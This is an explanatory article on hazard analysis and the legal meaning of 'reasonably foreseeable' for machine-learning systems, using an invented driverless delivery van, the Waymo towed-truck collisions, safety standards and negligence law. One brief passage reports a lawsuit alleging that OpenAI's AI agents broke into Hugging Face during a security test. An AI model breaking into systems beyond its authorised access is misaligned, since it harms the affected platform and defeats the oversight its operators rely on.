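# Reasonably foreseeable hazards and epistemic uncertainty in the safety analysis of machine-learning systems

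## Hazard analysis, learned components and the rule on foreseeable circumstances

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, which engineers begin before the system enters use and continue afterwards. Safety standards for process plants, railways, machinery and road vehicles require it, and the general standard behind them requires analysts to consider all "reasonably foreseeable circumstances", not only normal operation. This is hard to do when the system contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers have fitted to example data instead of writing it out as rules. The examples cover only some of the conditions the system will meet, and engineers cannot tell just by inspecting the component what it will do in the rest.

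The running example for what follows is an invented case. A company wants to put driverless delivery vans on the streets of one city. Each van uses a learned pedestrian detector to find people in its camera images. The company has logged 10,000 hours of test driving without an injury. It plans a fleet of 200 vans, each driving 10 hours a day. Together they will drive 2,000 hours a day, so they will match the total hours of the test programme in five days.

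### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. In the van's case, the moving van is the hazard, a woman crossing in front of it is in a hazardous situation, the van's failure to brake is the hazardous event, and her broken leg is the harm. Engineers often use "hazard" more loosely to mean the whole state of affairs just before the injury.

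Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. For example, a pedestrian who sees a van coming might be able to jump clear.

To analyse the risk, the engineer identifies the hazards and estimates how bad the harm from each could be and how likely it is. Ideally, the engineer would use the expected loss, averaged over all outcomes. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a commentary on two IEC standards, explains that this averaging is often impossible in practice, so engineers take the worst case as a conservative substitute. For the van, the worst case is a death, although many low-speed collisions would cause only bruises. The engineer then compares the estimate with the level of risk that society tolerates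 in that context, reduces the risk if it is too high, and estimates again. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

Two details of these definitions matter for learned components. ISO/IEC define risk analysis as a systematic use of "available information". In their usage, a safe product protects people from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and they reject the popular idea that it protects people from all hazards. An analysis can therefore satisfy the definitions even if the van later injures someone in a way the analysts never considered.

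### The rule in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. A van maker would work mainly to ISO 26262 and its companion standards for road vehicles, but these adapt the IEC 61508 process, at least in principle.

The rule on foreseeable circumstances is clause 7.4.2.3 in part 1 of the standard. The 2010 edition requires the analyst to determine the hazards, hazardous events and hazardous situations of the equipment and its control system "under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances". These include fault conditions, reasonably foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". The analyst must also include all relevant human factors and give particular attention to "abnormal or infrequent modes of operation".

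The clause covers a wide range of circumstances for the van. A cracked camera lens is a fault condition, and a teenager riding on the rear step is misuse that the van's makers could have predicted. Somebody may cover a sensor on purpose. Backing out of a blocked street is an infrequent mode of operation. A note to the clause adds that the safety functions themselves need checking for new hazards. Emergency braking is an obvious candidate, since a van that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

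ISO/IEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Their guide does not similarly define other reasonably foreseeable circumstances, such as weather, road layouts or strange objects. How far "reasonably foreseeable" extends to these is disputed, and the wording may soon change, since voting on a third edition closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026).

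### How a learned component gets its behaviour

Engineers usually build a detector like the van's by supervised learning. They collect a large set of images and label each one with the correct answer, such as "pedestrian". The detector is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm runs the images through the function, measures the error between the outputs and the labels, called the loss, and changes the parameters to reduce it. After many rounds, the engineers fix the parameters and install the detector in the van, without anyone having written down what a pedestrian looks like.

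The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes several problems that learned components pose for safety work. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about performance on new ones. Engineers cannot trust the component on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. Coverage is hard to define, because an image has so many pixel values that almost every image lies far from every other, and because many projects reuse data collected for another purpose. Inspectors also cannot look for the gaps by reading the network, as they can with written rules.

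The committee also notes that a 5 percent error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety practice for critical subsystems aims for failure rates below one in a billion. This comparison is rough because the first figure counts errors per image, safety engineers normally count failures per hour, and a van's sensors capture the same pedestrian in many successive frames. Still, no plausible conversion closes the gap, and the National Academies conclude that designers will have to build systems that can tolerate substantial uncertainty in what they perceive.

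Engineers use learned components largely because they want systems to work in open worlds, which are environments that nobody has fully mapped or modelled. Training data are most likely to fall short in these same environments.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Some of the analyst's uncertainty about the van is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance variation and remains however much anyone knows about the process. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, gives the example of a pedestrian who appears in the lane. Collecting more data will not make this less likely.

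Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and learning more can in principle reduce it. Uncertainty about how often a sensor misses pedestrians is epistemic, because the rate has some value that the engineers do not know, even though each miss may look like chance. Werling and colleagues give an example with a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar. In 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss none, one and two of them. The estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary miss and two imaginary encounters to each record, so that a sensor with no recorded misses does not get an estimated miss rate of zero.

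Suppose now that the car brakes whenever at least two of the three sensors see the pedestrian. It fails to brake if two or more of them miss, and the probability of that, if the sensors fail independently, is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

To support the same figure by testing the whole car as a closed box, the engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. Avoiding that much testing depends on two assumptions. The first is that the sensors fail independently, which is false in any condition that blinds two of them at once. The second is that the sampled encounters are representative, so the calculation does not apply to kinds of encounter missing from the sample.

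Ontological uncertainty arises when an analysis has no category for something that may happen. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by the Bosch engineers Gansch and Adee (2023), defines it as a model's complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system. Electric scooters are a clear example from driving. Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), points out that they were not part of road traffic a decade earlier. An analyst at that time would have left scooters out of the analysis entirely, rather than estimating their risk wrongly.

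The line between ontological and epistemic uncertainty is not sharp. Volvo's large-animal detection failed on kangaroos in Australia because of the way they move, and Adee counts this as ontological too. Everyone in Australia knew about kangaroos, so the gap was in the model rather than in general knowledge. The problem could equally be called epistemic, because the engineers had the category "large animal" but did not know how the detector would respond to one member of it. Gansch and Adee acknowledge the overlap and offer a rule of thumb that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness.

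Researchers differ on how much it matters to distinguish types of uncertainty. Werling and colleagues find the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty sometimes hard to draw and "not crucial", since probability theory can propagate both into a single estimate of risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, prefer to separate risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known, from epistemic uncertainty, where it is unknown or only partly known. Gansch and Adee use the type of uncertainty to choose the remedy, since more observation reduces epistemic uncertainty, but ontological uncertainty requires studying the environment afresh and extending the model.

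Their own worked example shows a weakness in the single estimate. A camera system classifies objects as cars or pedestrians, and the engineers add a third possibility, "unknown", to which they assign a probability of 0.1. This lets them complete the calculation, but the 0.1 is a belief with no set of observations to support it, whereas the miss rates are based on 1,000 encounters. An analyst can combine all three kinds of uncertainty into one figure for a final estimate but should still keep a record of which is which, because another month of test driving will reduce some of them and not others.

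### Jacobs's objection, and a correction

Jacobs (2018), in *Safety through Machine Learning Applications*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined whether each hazard and risk requirement of IEC 61508 can be applied to machine learning. Jacobs argues against the rule on foreseeable circumstances that people cannot foresee all circumstances, because of epistemic uncertainty. The thesis quotes a shorter wording of the rule than the 2010 text, one that leaves out malevolent action, but the objection applies to both.

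The clause covers only reasonably foreseeable circumstances, so an analyst who overlooks something nobody could have foreseen has not broken the rule. The objection therefore fails if taken literally, but it holds in a narrower form. With a learned component, it is unclear which conditions a reasonable analyst should have foreseen, because a detail that no human driver would notice may change the output.

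Jacobs's point about likelihood is stronger. The standard requires the analyst to evaluate the likelihood of each hazardous event and estimate the risk, but Jacobs finds no guidance in it on how to do so when the knowledge is missing. The van's analysts can quickly list "detector misses a person in a wheelchair at night" as a hazard, but they may not have the evidence to assign it a rate. In the finished table, a blank, a guess and a well-supported estimate can look alike.

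A further criticism is that the standard requires engineers to identify which components contribute to each hazardous event, which they cannot do well when one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The problem is less severe for the van because its detector is a separate component whose output engineers can check.

Jacobs holds in the thesis that IEC 61508 assumes deterministic equipment, while machine-learning applications are non-deterministic "since they are trained from incomplete training sets". The training sets are incomplete, but that does not make the applications non-deterministic. Once the engineers have fixed its parameters, a trained network is a function that usually gives the same output for the same input. (Exceptions include designs that draw random numbers while running or go on learning in use, and parallel hardware can introduce tiny numerical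 differences.) The engineers do not know, however, which function the training produced. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that where training samples are absent, the learned function depends entirely on its inductive bias, meaning the method's built-in preferences for some functions over others.

The detector's errors look random on the street because no two images are exactly the same. An analyst can legitimately describe them with a probability, as Werling and colleagues do with their sensors, as long as the analyst remembers that the randomness comes from which scenes the van encounters.

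If the van misses a pedestrian, its engineers can replay the recorded images and expect to see the same miss, which helps them find the cause. For the same reason, running the detector a second time on the same frame would not catch the miss. All 200 vans also carry the same learned function and share its weaknesses, whereas a worn brake line affects only one van. An analyst who treats the detector's misses as independent random failures in each van will underestimate how often they recur under the same conditions.

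### Three separate difficulties

The phrase "not all circumstances can be foreseen" runs together three difficulties that the van's analysts should keep apart:

- A circumstance nobody listed. A man carries a large mirror across the road, and the camera sees mostly reflected sky. The analysis has no entry for this, so nobody has tested it or asked how often it happens.
- A listed circumstance in which the component's response is unknown. The analysts wrote down "person under an umbrella, pushing a pram, in heavy rain at dusk". The training images contain hardly any such person, and nobody has tried the detector on one.
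- A listed circumstance whose frequency is unknown. The company has staged children running out from between parked cars several hundred times, with dummies on a test track, and knows how the detector responds. It does not know how often children do this along the delivery routes.

In the terms used above, an unlisted circumstance is a case of ontological uncertainty for the analysis, whether nobody could have thought of it or the team just forgot it. An unknown response and an unknown frequency are both cases of epistemic uncertainty. The mirror case calls for a better search, the umbrella case for tests of the detector, and the case of the children for a count of what happens on real streets. More staged runs with dummies would not add to that count.

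A circumstance can also move from one heading to another. Once somebody thinks of the mirror, it goes on the list, although nobody yet knows how the system will respond to it or how often it will occur. A successful search for hazards therefore makes the list of open questions longer, at least for a time, and a manager would be wrong to take that as a sign that the product is getting worse.

The company's clean test log is of limited help with rare circumstances. If a circumstance turns up at random about once in 10,000 hours of driving, the log has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no instance of it, but the full fleet would meet it about every five days.

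## Settling what "reasonably foreseeable" requires

The van's analysts have to decide when their list of circumstances is long enough to satisfy the rule, but IEC 61508 contains no test for this. "Reasonably foreseeable" has at least five possible meanings, which lead to different lists.

### Five readings

- Actual knowledge. A circumstance counts if the team knew about it. The analyst writes down what the engineers, testers and drivers already know.
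- Diligent team. A circumstance counts if a competent and diligent team would have found it. The analyst has to search, using the methods that good practitioners use, and keep a record of the search.
- Frequency. A circumstance counts if it occurs more often than a set rate. The analyst has to choose the rate and estimate how often each circumstance occurs.
- Careful human. A circumstance counts if a careful person doing the same job in the same place would anticipate it. For the van, the analyst considers what a good driver would watch for on that street.
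- Kind of harm. A circumstance counts if it leads to a kind of harm that anyone could have predicted, whatever the exact course of events. The analyst lists the harms and has to guard against each one, even by routes that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the van's pedestrian detector mistakes people in coats with broad horizontal stripes for road barriers, and nobody at the company knows this. The van then plans a path close beside them, as it would for a barrier. The training images contain few such coats, and none appeared during the test drives.

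On the actual-knowledge reading, the striped coat does not count. The less a company tests, the fewer hazards it knows about and has to list, so companies benefit from not looking. Lawyers rejected this reading long ago. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, quotes the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who in 1881 would excuse only people who "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen" harm. Actual knowledge still works as a minimum, since a team has no excuse for leaving out a hazard it knew about.

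Whether a diligent team would have found the coat depends on what such teams normally do. If they routinely compare miss rates across types of clothing, the coat counts as reasonably foreseeable. If nobody in the industry does this, it may not, and a careless industry could set itself a low standard. Abungu cites cases in which American courts held that industry custom can fall short of reasonable care. The makers know that the detector has weak points they have not found, so a diligent team would keep looking for them and design the van to cope with any it misses.

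A frequency threshold is less objective than it sounds, because nobody will count striped coats until somebody suspects that stripes matter. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides up the circumstances. Suppose the company ignores anything that a van meets less than once in 100,000 hours. There may be a thousand kinds of odd encounter, each of which a van meets once in a million hours. Each kind falls below the threshold, but a van meets one of them every thousand hours on average, or twice a day across the full fleet.

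A careful driver expects people to step into the road but has no reason to think that stripes make them harder to see. The careful-human reading therefore covers the pedestrian but doesn't help the analyst find the detector's difficulty with stripes. It works better as a standard for how the van must perform than as a way to search for hazards. Even as a standard, it may be too low where the van has an advantage, such as a radar that works in the dark.

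If only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, the coat clearly counts, because anyone could predict that a van might hit a pedestrian. The company cannot excuse a collision by pointing to the strange way it happened. However, this reading does not help the analyst find the coat or decide when to stop searching. It mainly affects design. For example, the company might make the van slow down near anything upright at the kerb, whether the detector labels it a person or a barrier.

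A team can combine the readings by listing harms by kind, searching for routes to them as a diligent team would, and judging the van's performance against a careful driver's. It can use frequencies to decide what to test first, but it should not remove a harm from the list just because its frequency is low.

### What the standards and laws require

Engineers still work to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. IEC lists the third edition as in development, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition has more detailed competence requirements and adds requirements for the independence of those who carry out safety assurance. Both changes fit the diligent-team reading because they concern who does the work and who checks it.

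The third edition also divides software into three technology classes, taken from ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Engineers can develop and review class I software using existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II software, but engineers can identify further methods that would give it the properties it needs. For class III software, they cannot identify such methods.

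BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the 2025 draft of part 1 that the British standards body published for comment, applies to class I as it stands and to class II only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although a note allows engineers to apply the standard's safety integrity levels (graded targets for reliability) to the hardware that runs such software. BSI's draft of part 3, on software, mentions all three classes, but in an incomplete sentence that does not settle what applies to class III.

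The van's detector probably belongs in class II at best, and a company that wants to follow the new approach for such a detector has to work from drafts for now, because ISO/IEC TS 22440 is unfinished. Part 1 will contain requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's page for part 1, lists three uses that part 1 covers: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2 includes "the unpredictability of AI behavior in complex scenarios" among the problems that the series will examine. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of part 3 on 11 April 2026.

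For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the system's specification or performance is inadequate. The detector's trouble with striped coats is a hazard of this type. The standard's goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk" from such shortcomings. Its scope, as published by the Estonian standards body EVS, includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but not "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". IEC 61508 requires an analyst to consider somebody who covers a sensor on purpose, but ISO 21448 arguably excludes that case. ISO 21448 also has a procedure for scenarios nobody has identified yet, so a list of known hazards is not enough.

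ISO 14971 (2019), which makers of medical devices use, separates the hazard from the events that lead to harm. The manufacturer must identify "known and foreseeable hazards" and then consider the "reasonably foreseeable sequences or combinations of events" that could lead from each one to a hazardous situation. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, it must list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk. A hazard with no known rate therefore stays in the analysis because of how severe the harm could be, which partly answers Jacobs's complaint that IEC 61508 gives no guidance on missing likelihoods.

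Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and any others found in data from systems already in use. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law. The van is mostly outside Article 9, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to vehicle-approval law.

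Vehicle-approval law relies more on the careful human driver as a standard. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver stays ready to take over, and it prohibits collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A crash that a careful driver would have seen coming but could not have avoided is therefore not a breach. Engineers have tried to define "foreseeable" in this rule as a numerical limit on frequency.

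Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of several such laws in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*. They found that neither Regulation 157 nor EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers more highly automated vehicles, defines risk. But both define unreasonable risk as a level of risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

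On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted a broader regulation, which will be Regulation 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as part of the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists goods vehicles among the categories it covers, so it could apply to a delivery van. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They do this with a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the software company AUTOCRYPT, a related UN technical regulation again uses "reasonably foreseeable and preventable",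 with a competent human driver as the benchmark.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tests safety by whether a vehicle travels "to an acceptably safe standard", rather than by foreseeability. The government must write safety principles that make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This wording leaves room for averaging, so a fleet that was safer than human drivers overall might pass even if one of its vehicles ran over a person in a striped coat whom any driver would have seen. Regulation 157 prohibits particular collisions, so that collision would still breach it. The Act needs further regulations to take full effect, and in June 2025 the government said it was aiming for the second half of 2027.

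Germany's regulation on driverless vehicles contains a much stricter provision. The authority must withdraw a vehicle's permit if it becomes apparent that hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", even if no one could have foreseen them. Nolte and colleagues point out that this would prohibit automated driving if taken literally. Elsewhere, the regulation accepts a risk similar to that of ordinary local traffic.

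| Text | Closest reading | Does it apply to the van? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Diligent team | Indirectly, through road-vehicle standards |
| ISO 21448 | Diligent team | Yes |
| ISO 14971 | Diligent team | No, medical devices only |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Diligent team, with updates from use | Mostly not |
| UN Regulation 157 | Careful human, for each collision | No, the van has no driver |
| UN Regulation 185 | Probably careful human | Yes, in countries that adopt it |
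| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Careful human, for overall safety | Yes, in Great Britain |

### How finely to describe a circumstance

All five readings depend on how broadly the analyst describes the circumstance. Almost any accident counts as foreseeable if the description is broad enough, and almost none does if it includes every detail.

Two collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, illustrate the problem. On 11 December 2023 a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of a road. The pickup hung at an angle, partly in the next lane. A driverless Waymo car in that lane came up behind the pickup and hit it with the car's front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car was carrying riders, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024)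 says the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because it kept pointing in a different direction from the tow truck.

An analyst could have described this event in advance in any of these ways:

- A vehicle ahead moves differently from what the software predicts.
- A truck is towing another vehicle.
- A towed vehicle hangs at an angle and sticks out into the next lane.
- The rearmost axle of a towed vehicle has turned wheels, so the vehicle stays at an angle and does not follow in the tow truck's track.
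- A tow truck pulls a backwards pickup along a turn lane in Phoenix on 11 December.

A self-driving car is certain to encounter a vehicle that moves unexpectedly, but that description is too vague to test. Towed vehicles are common, and the engineers could have learned from any tow-truck driver that some of them stick out. The description with the turned wheels is close to the one in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which the company filed with the American road-safety regulator. In it, Waymo calls such an encounter "exceptionally rare". This is plausible, since its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver by then, but it applies only to the narrow description. Vehicles that stick out while on tow, for whatever reason, must be more common.

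A team with a frequency threshold could therefore have included or excluded the event, depending on how the team described it. A careful driver would have seen part of a truck in the lane and kept back, without knowing the angle of its wheels. A diligent team might well have thought of the event after spending an afternoon with a towing company.

A reasonable choice is the broadest description that a single test or safety measure can cover. Here that might be "a vehicle whose body points in a different direction from its movement". This includes skidding cars and jackknifed trailers as well as the pickup, and engineers can simulate it. Prediction software could easily assume that vehicles travel the way they point, and the simulation would test that assumption too.

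The description of a hazard should leave out details such as the city or the colour of the truck unless they change how the system responds. With a learned component, nobody knows beforehand which details change the response, so the analysts have to vary them in tests. They should also settle the description before they estimate how often the hazard occurs, or they will be tempted to narrow the description until the rate looks acceptable.

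The second collision weakens the rarity argument. While the tow truck was on the road, every Waymo car that came up behind it would face the same rare arrangement with the same software. The risk of another collision was therefore far higher than the long-run rate implied. Waymo estimated that all 444 recalled vehicles had the defect.

The first collision also changed what Waymo could foresee. Waymo's report does not record when its staff learned of that collision, so it is unclear whether anyone could have warned the second car. The van company could prepare for a case like this by giving its operators a way to warn the whole fleet about an obstacle within minutes.

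### How courts judge after someone is hurt

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Abungu explains that American state courts may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach was a close enough cause of the injury (proximate cause). The injured person usually describes the risk in general terms, while the defendant describes the exact chain of events and calls it too remote or novel.

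At the breach stage, juries consider how likely harm was, how severe it could be and what precautions were available. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand put this as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. This is close to an engineer's risk assessment, and the level of description affects it in the same way. P is tiny for "van hits a person in a striped coat", and nobody at the company had an estimate of it. But slowing down near anything upright at the kerb would protect many other people whom the detector might miss, so the relevant P is the probability for all of them together.

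The exact injury does not have to be foreseeable at this stage. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Although the damages differ greatly, both are equally negligent because they exposed others to the same range of dangers.

At the proximate-cause stage, juries look more closely at what happened. One court's test was whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the person injured was unforeseeable.

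Two British cases show how hard it is to separate the kind of harm from the way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy was severely burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, and a reaction threw the hot liquid over a man nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because it treated the eruption as a different danger from an ordinary splash. A splash would also have burned him, so a broader description of the danger could have produced the opposite result.

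A company whose van hits a person in a striped coat would probably not succeed in arguing that the accident was unforeseeable. People expect vehicles to hit pedestrians sometimes, although the reason for this error is strange. It would be harder to decide whether the company took reasonable care, including whether it should have tested the detector on more kinds of clothing.

Courts are supposed to decide such questions by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, which is difficult once everyone knows what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Badly towed trucks seem an obvious test case now, partly because two cars hit one. A dated record of the search for hazards helps a court avoid hindsight bias, especially if it includes which circumstances the team set aside and why.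 The same record can also hurt the company, since it proves what the team knew.

Foreseeability is now also an issue in lawsuits against AI developers. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. According to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on this claim.

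### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it is defective.

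The manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is stricter than the diligent-team reading because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. It covers the time when the product came onto the market and any later period when the manufacturer still controlled it. A company that can update its vans' software may therefore have to keep up with what researchers and other companies discover after the launch. Member states can exclude the defence for some products.

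It is uncertain how this defence applies to learned components, and courts have not yet had a chance to rule on it under the new directive. The van company could argue that no known method finds every weak point in a detector. The injured person could reply that finding this one took only a picture of somebody in a striped coat. The reply looks stronger, because the test under the directive is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and the obstacle was the number of pictures to try rather than a gap in science.

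In the towed-truck case, Waymo began installing corrected software on 20 December 2023, nine days after the collisions. This suggests that engineers could find the problem once they knew where to look, but not that they would have found it before the collisions.

### Two proposals for AI behaviour

Abungu wants American courts to change how they treat foreseeability when someone injured by an autonomous AI agent sues its developer. The change concerns only the duty stage, where a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. Some state courts in effect always presume at this stage that harm was foreseeable, and Abungu would not change their approach. Others presume the same but let policy reasons override the presumption, which Abungu would allow only in extraordinary situations, such as a threat to national security. Abungu would have courts in states such as New York, which now examine the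 facts of each case, treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended).

In Abungu's example, a hospital uses an AI agent to assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state whose courts examine each case closely, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error, and might win at once. Under the proposal, the case would go to a jury, which would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether the harm was close enough to the risk.

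The main argument for the change is that developers choose to build systems that are hard to understand. They could use simpler, more transparent models but prefer accuracy and efficiency, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. Abungu mostly rejects the reply that opacity comes from the technology itself, arguing that developers could still have reduced the opacity.

The argument is weaker for a pedestrian detector because the simple models Abungu mentions, such as small decision trees, would be much worse at finding people in street images. A transparent detector that misses more pedestrians would not make anyone safer. But the van company chose to put the detector on public streets without a driver, and that choice can support the same conclusion.

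The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object more generally to removing foreseeability from the duty stage, because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that developers might respond with general precautions. The van example supports this answer, because driving more slowly past people and barriers protects even against weak points nobody has found. The proposal would probably change little for road accidents, because hitting a pedestrian is already a familiar kind of harm, but it matters more for cases like the hospital's, where the route to injury is new.

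*The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft article by Rane, argues that ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour and that the developers who could investigate it have little reason to. Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not make decisions with a significant possibility of harm to people. Developers could rebut these presumptions with evidence, including published analyses of the system's behaviour, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and data and code that others can check. They would also need a new review before anyone used the system for a different purpose.

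European approval law already requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to prove safety first. The change would be greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Some of the questions Rane suggests for courts would be useful in either place, such as who supplied the test data and whether anyone removed bad results. They would expose a company that had avoided learning about its product's weaknesses.

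The proposed tests are less convincing as a way to find rare problems. A representative sample of city driving will contain few striped coats and hardly any badly towed trucks because both are rare, which is also why the company's own test log contained none. Rane also wants developers to publish "the full scope of model behavior", which is impossible for a detector that could receive more different images than anyone could test.

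Rane suggests that a self-driving company might become less responsible for accidents if it published data on its cars' dangerous behaviour, because the harm would then be more foreseeable to others. In a negligence case, however, the data could work against the company, since it would prove that the company knew of the danger and kept its cars on the road. Publication helps only if somebody can act on it. A pedestrian in a striped coat can do little with a published miss rate, but a city could use it to keep the vans off busy streets until the company fixes the detector.

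## Describing the operating conditions and searching them for hazards

Even a diligent team cannot search every possible situation for hazards, so it first writes down the conditions in which the system should work, called the operational design domain. The team then looks for hazards within those conditions, using several methods that have different starting points and miss different hazards.

### Writing an operational design domain

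Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, quote the car industry's usual definition of an operational design domain, which comes from the standards body SAE International. The domain is the set of conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

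Uber set limits on the operating conditions of the self-driving cars it was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists them. The cars could drive themselves at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural roads but not highways, day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would not start away from the mapped routes, but the human operator had to enforce the weather limits. The limits did not cover what other people might do.

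The delivery van's domain might look like this:

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | How the van can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets | Motorways, unmapped streets | Its position on the map |
| Speed | Up to 40 km/h | Anything faster | Wheel sensors |
| Light | Daylight, lit streets at night | Unlit streets at night | Clock, map, camera |
| Rain | Up to 4 mm an hour | Heavier rain, snow, ice | Rain sensor, weather service |
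| People | Anyone, crossing anywhere | Nobody | Not applicable |

The table needs its last column because a limit protects people only if something enforces it. The National Academies point out that a system often has to use learned components to detect whether it is inside its domain, so it will sometimes be wrong. For example, a system whose camera works poorly in fog may also be poor at recognising fog.

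The company can choose the streets, hours and speeds, but it cannot control who walks into the road. Writing "pedestrians cross only at marked crossings" into the domain would shorten the analysis without changing where pedestrians cross. Exclusions should therefore be limits that the van or its operators can enforce.

### Why the list leaves things out

Abrecht and colleagues use an intersection to show why a written description of the operating domain can only be coarse. To plan a route through the intersection, engineers need a description of the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. To test a camera, they also need to describe the lighting, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view. If they keep adding detail, they end up describing pixels, and the number of combinations is practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to find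 every property that matters.

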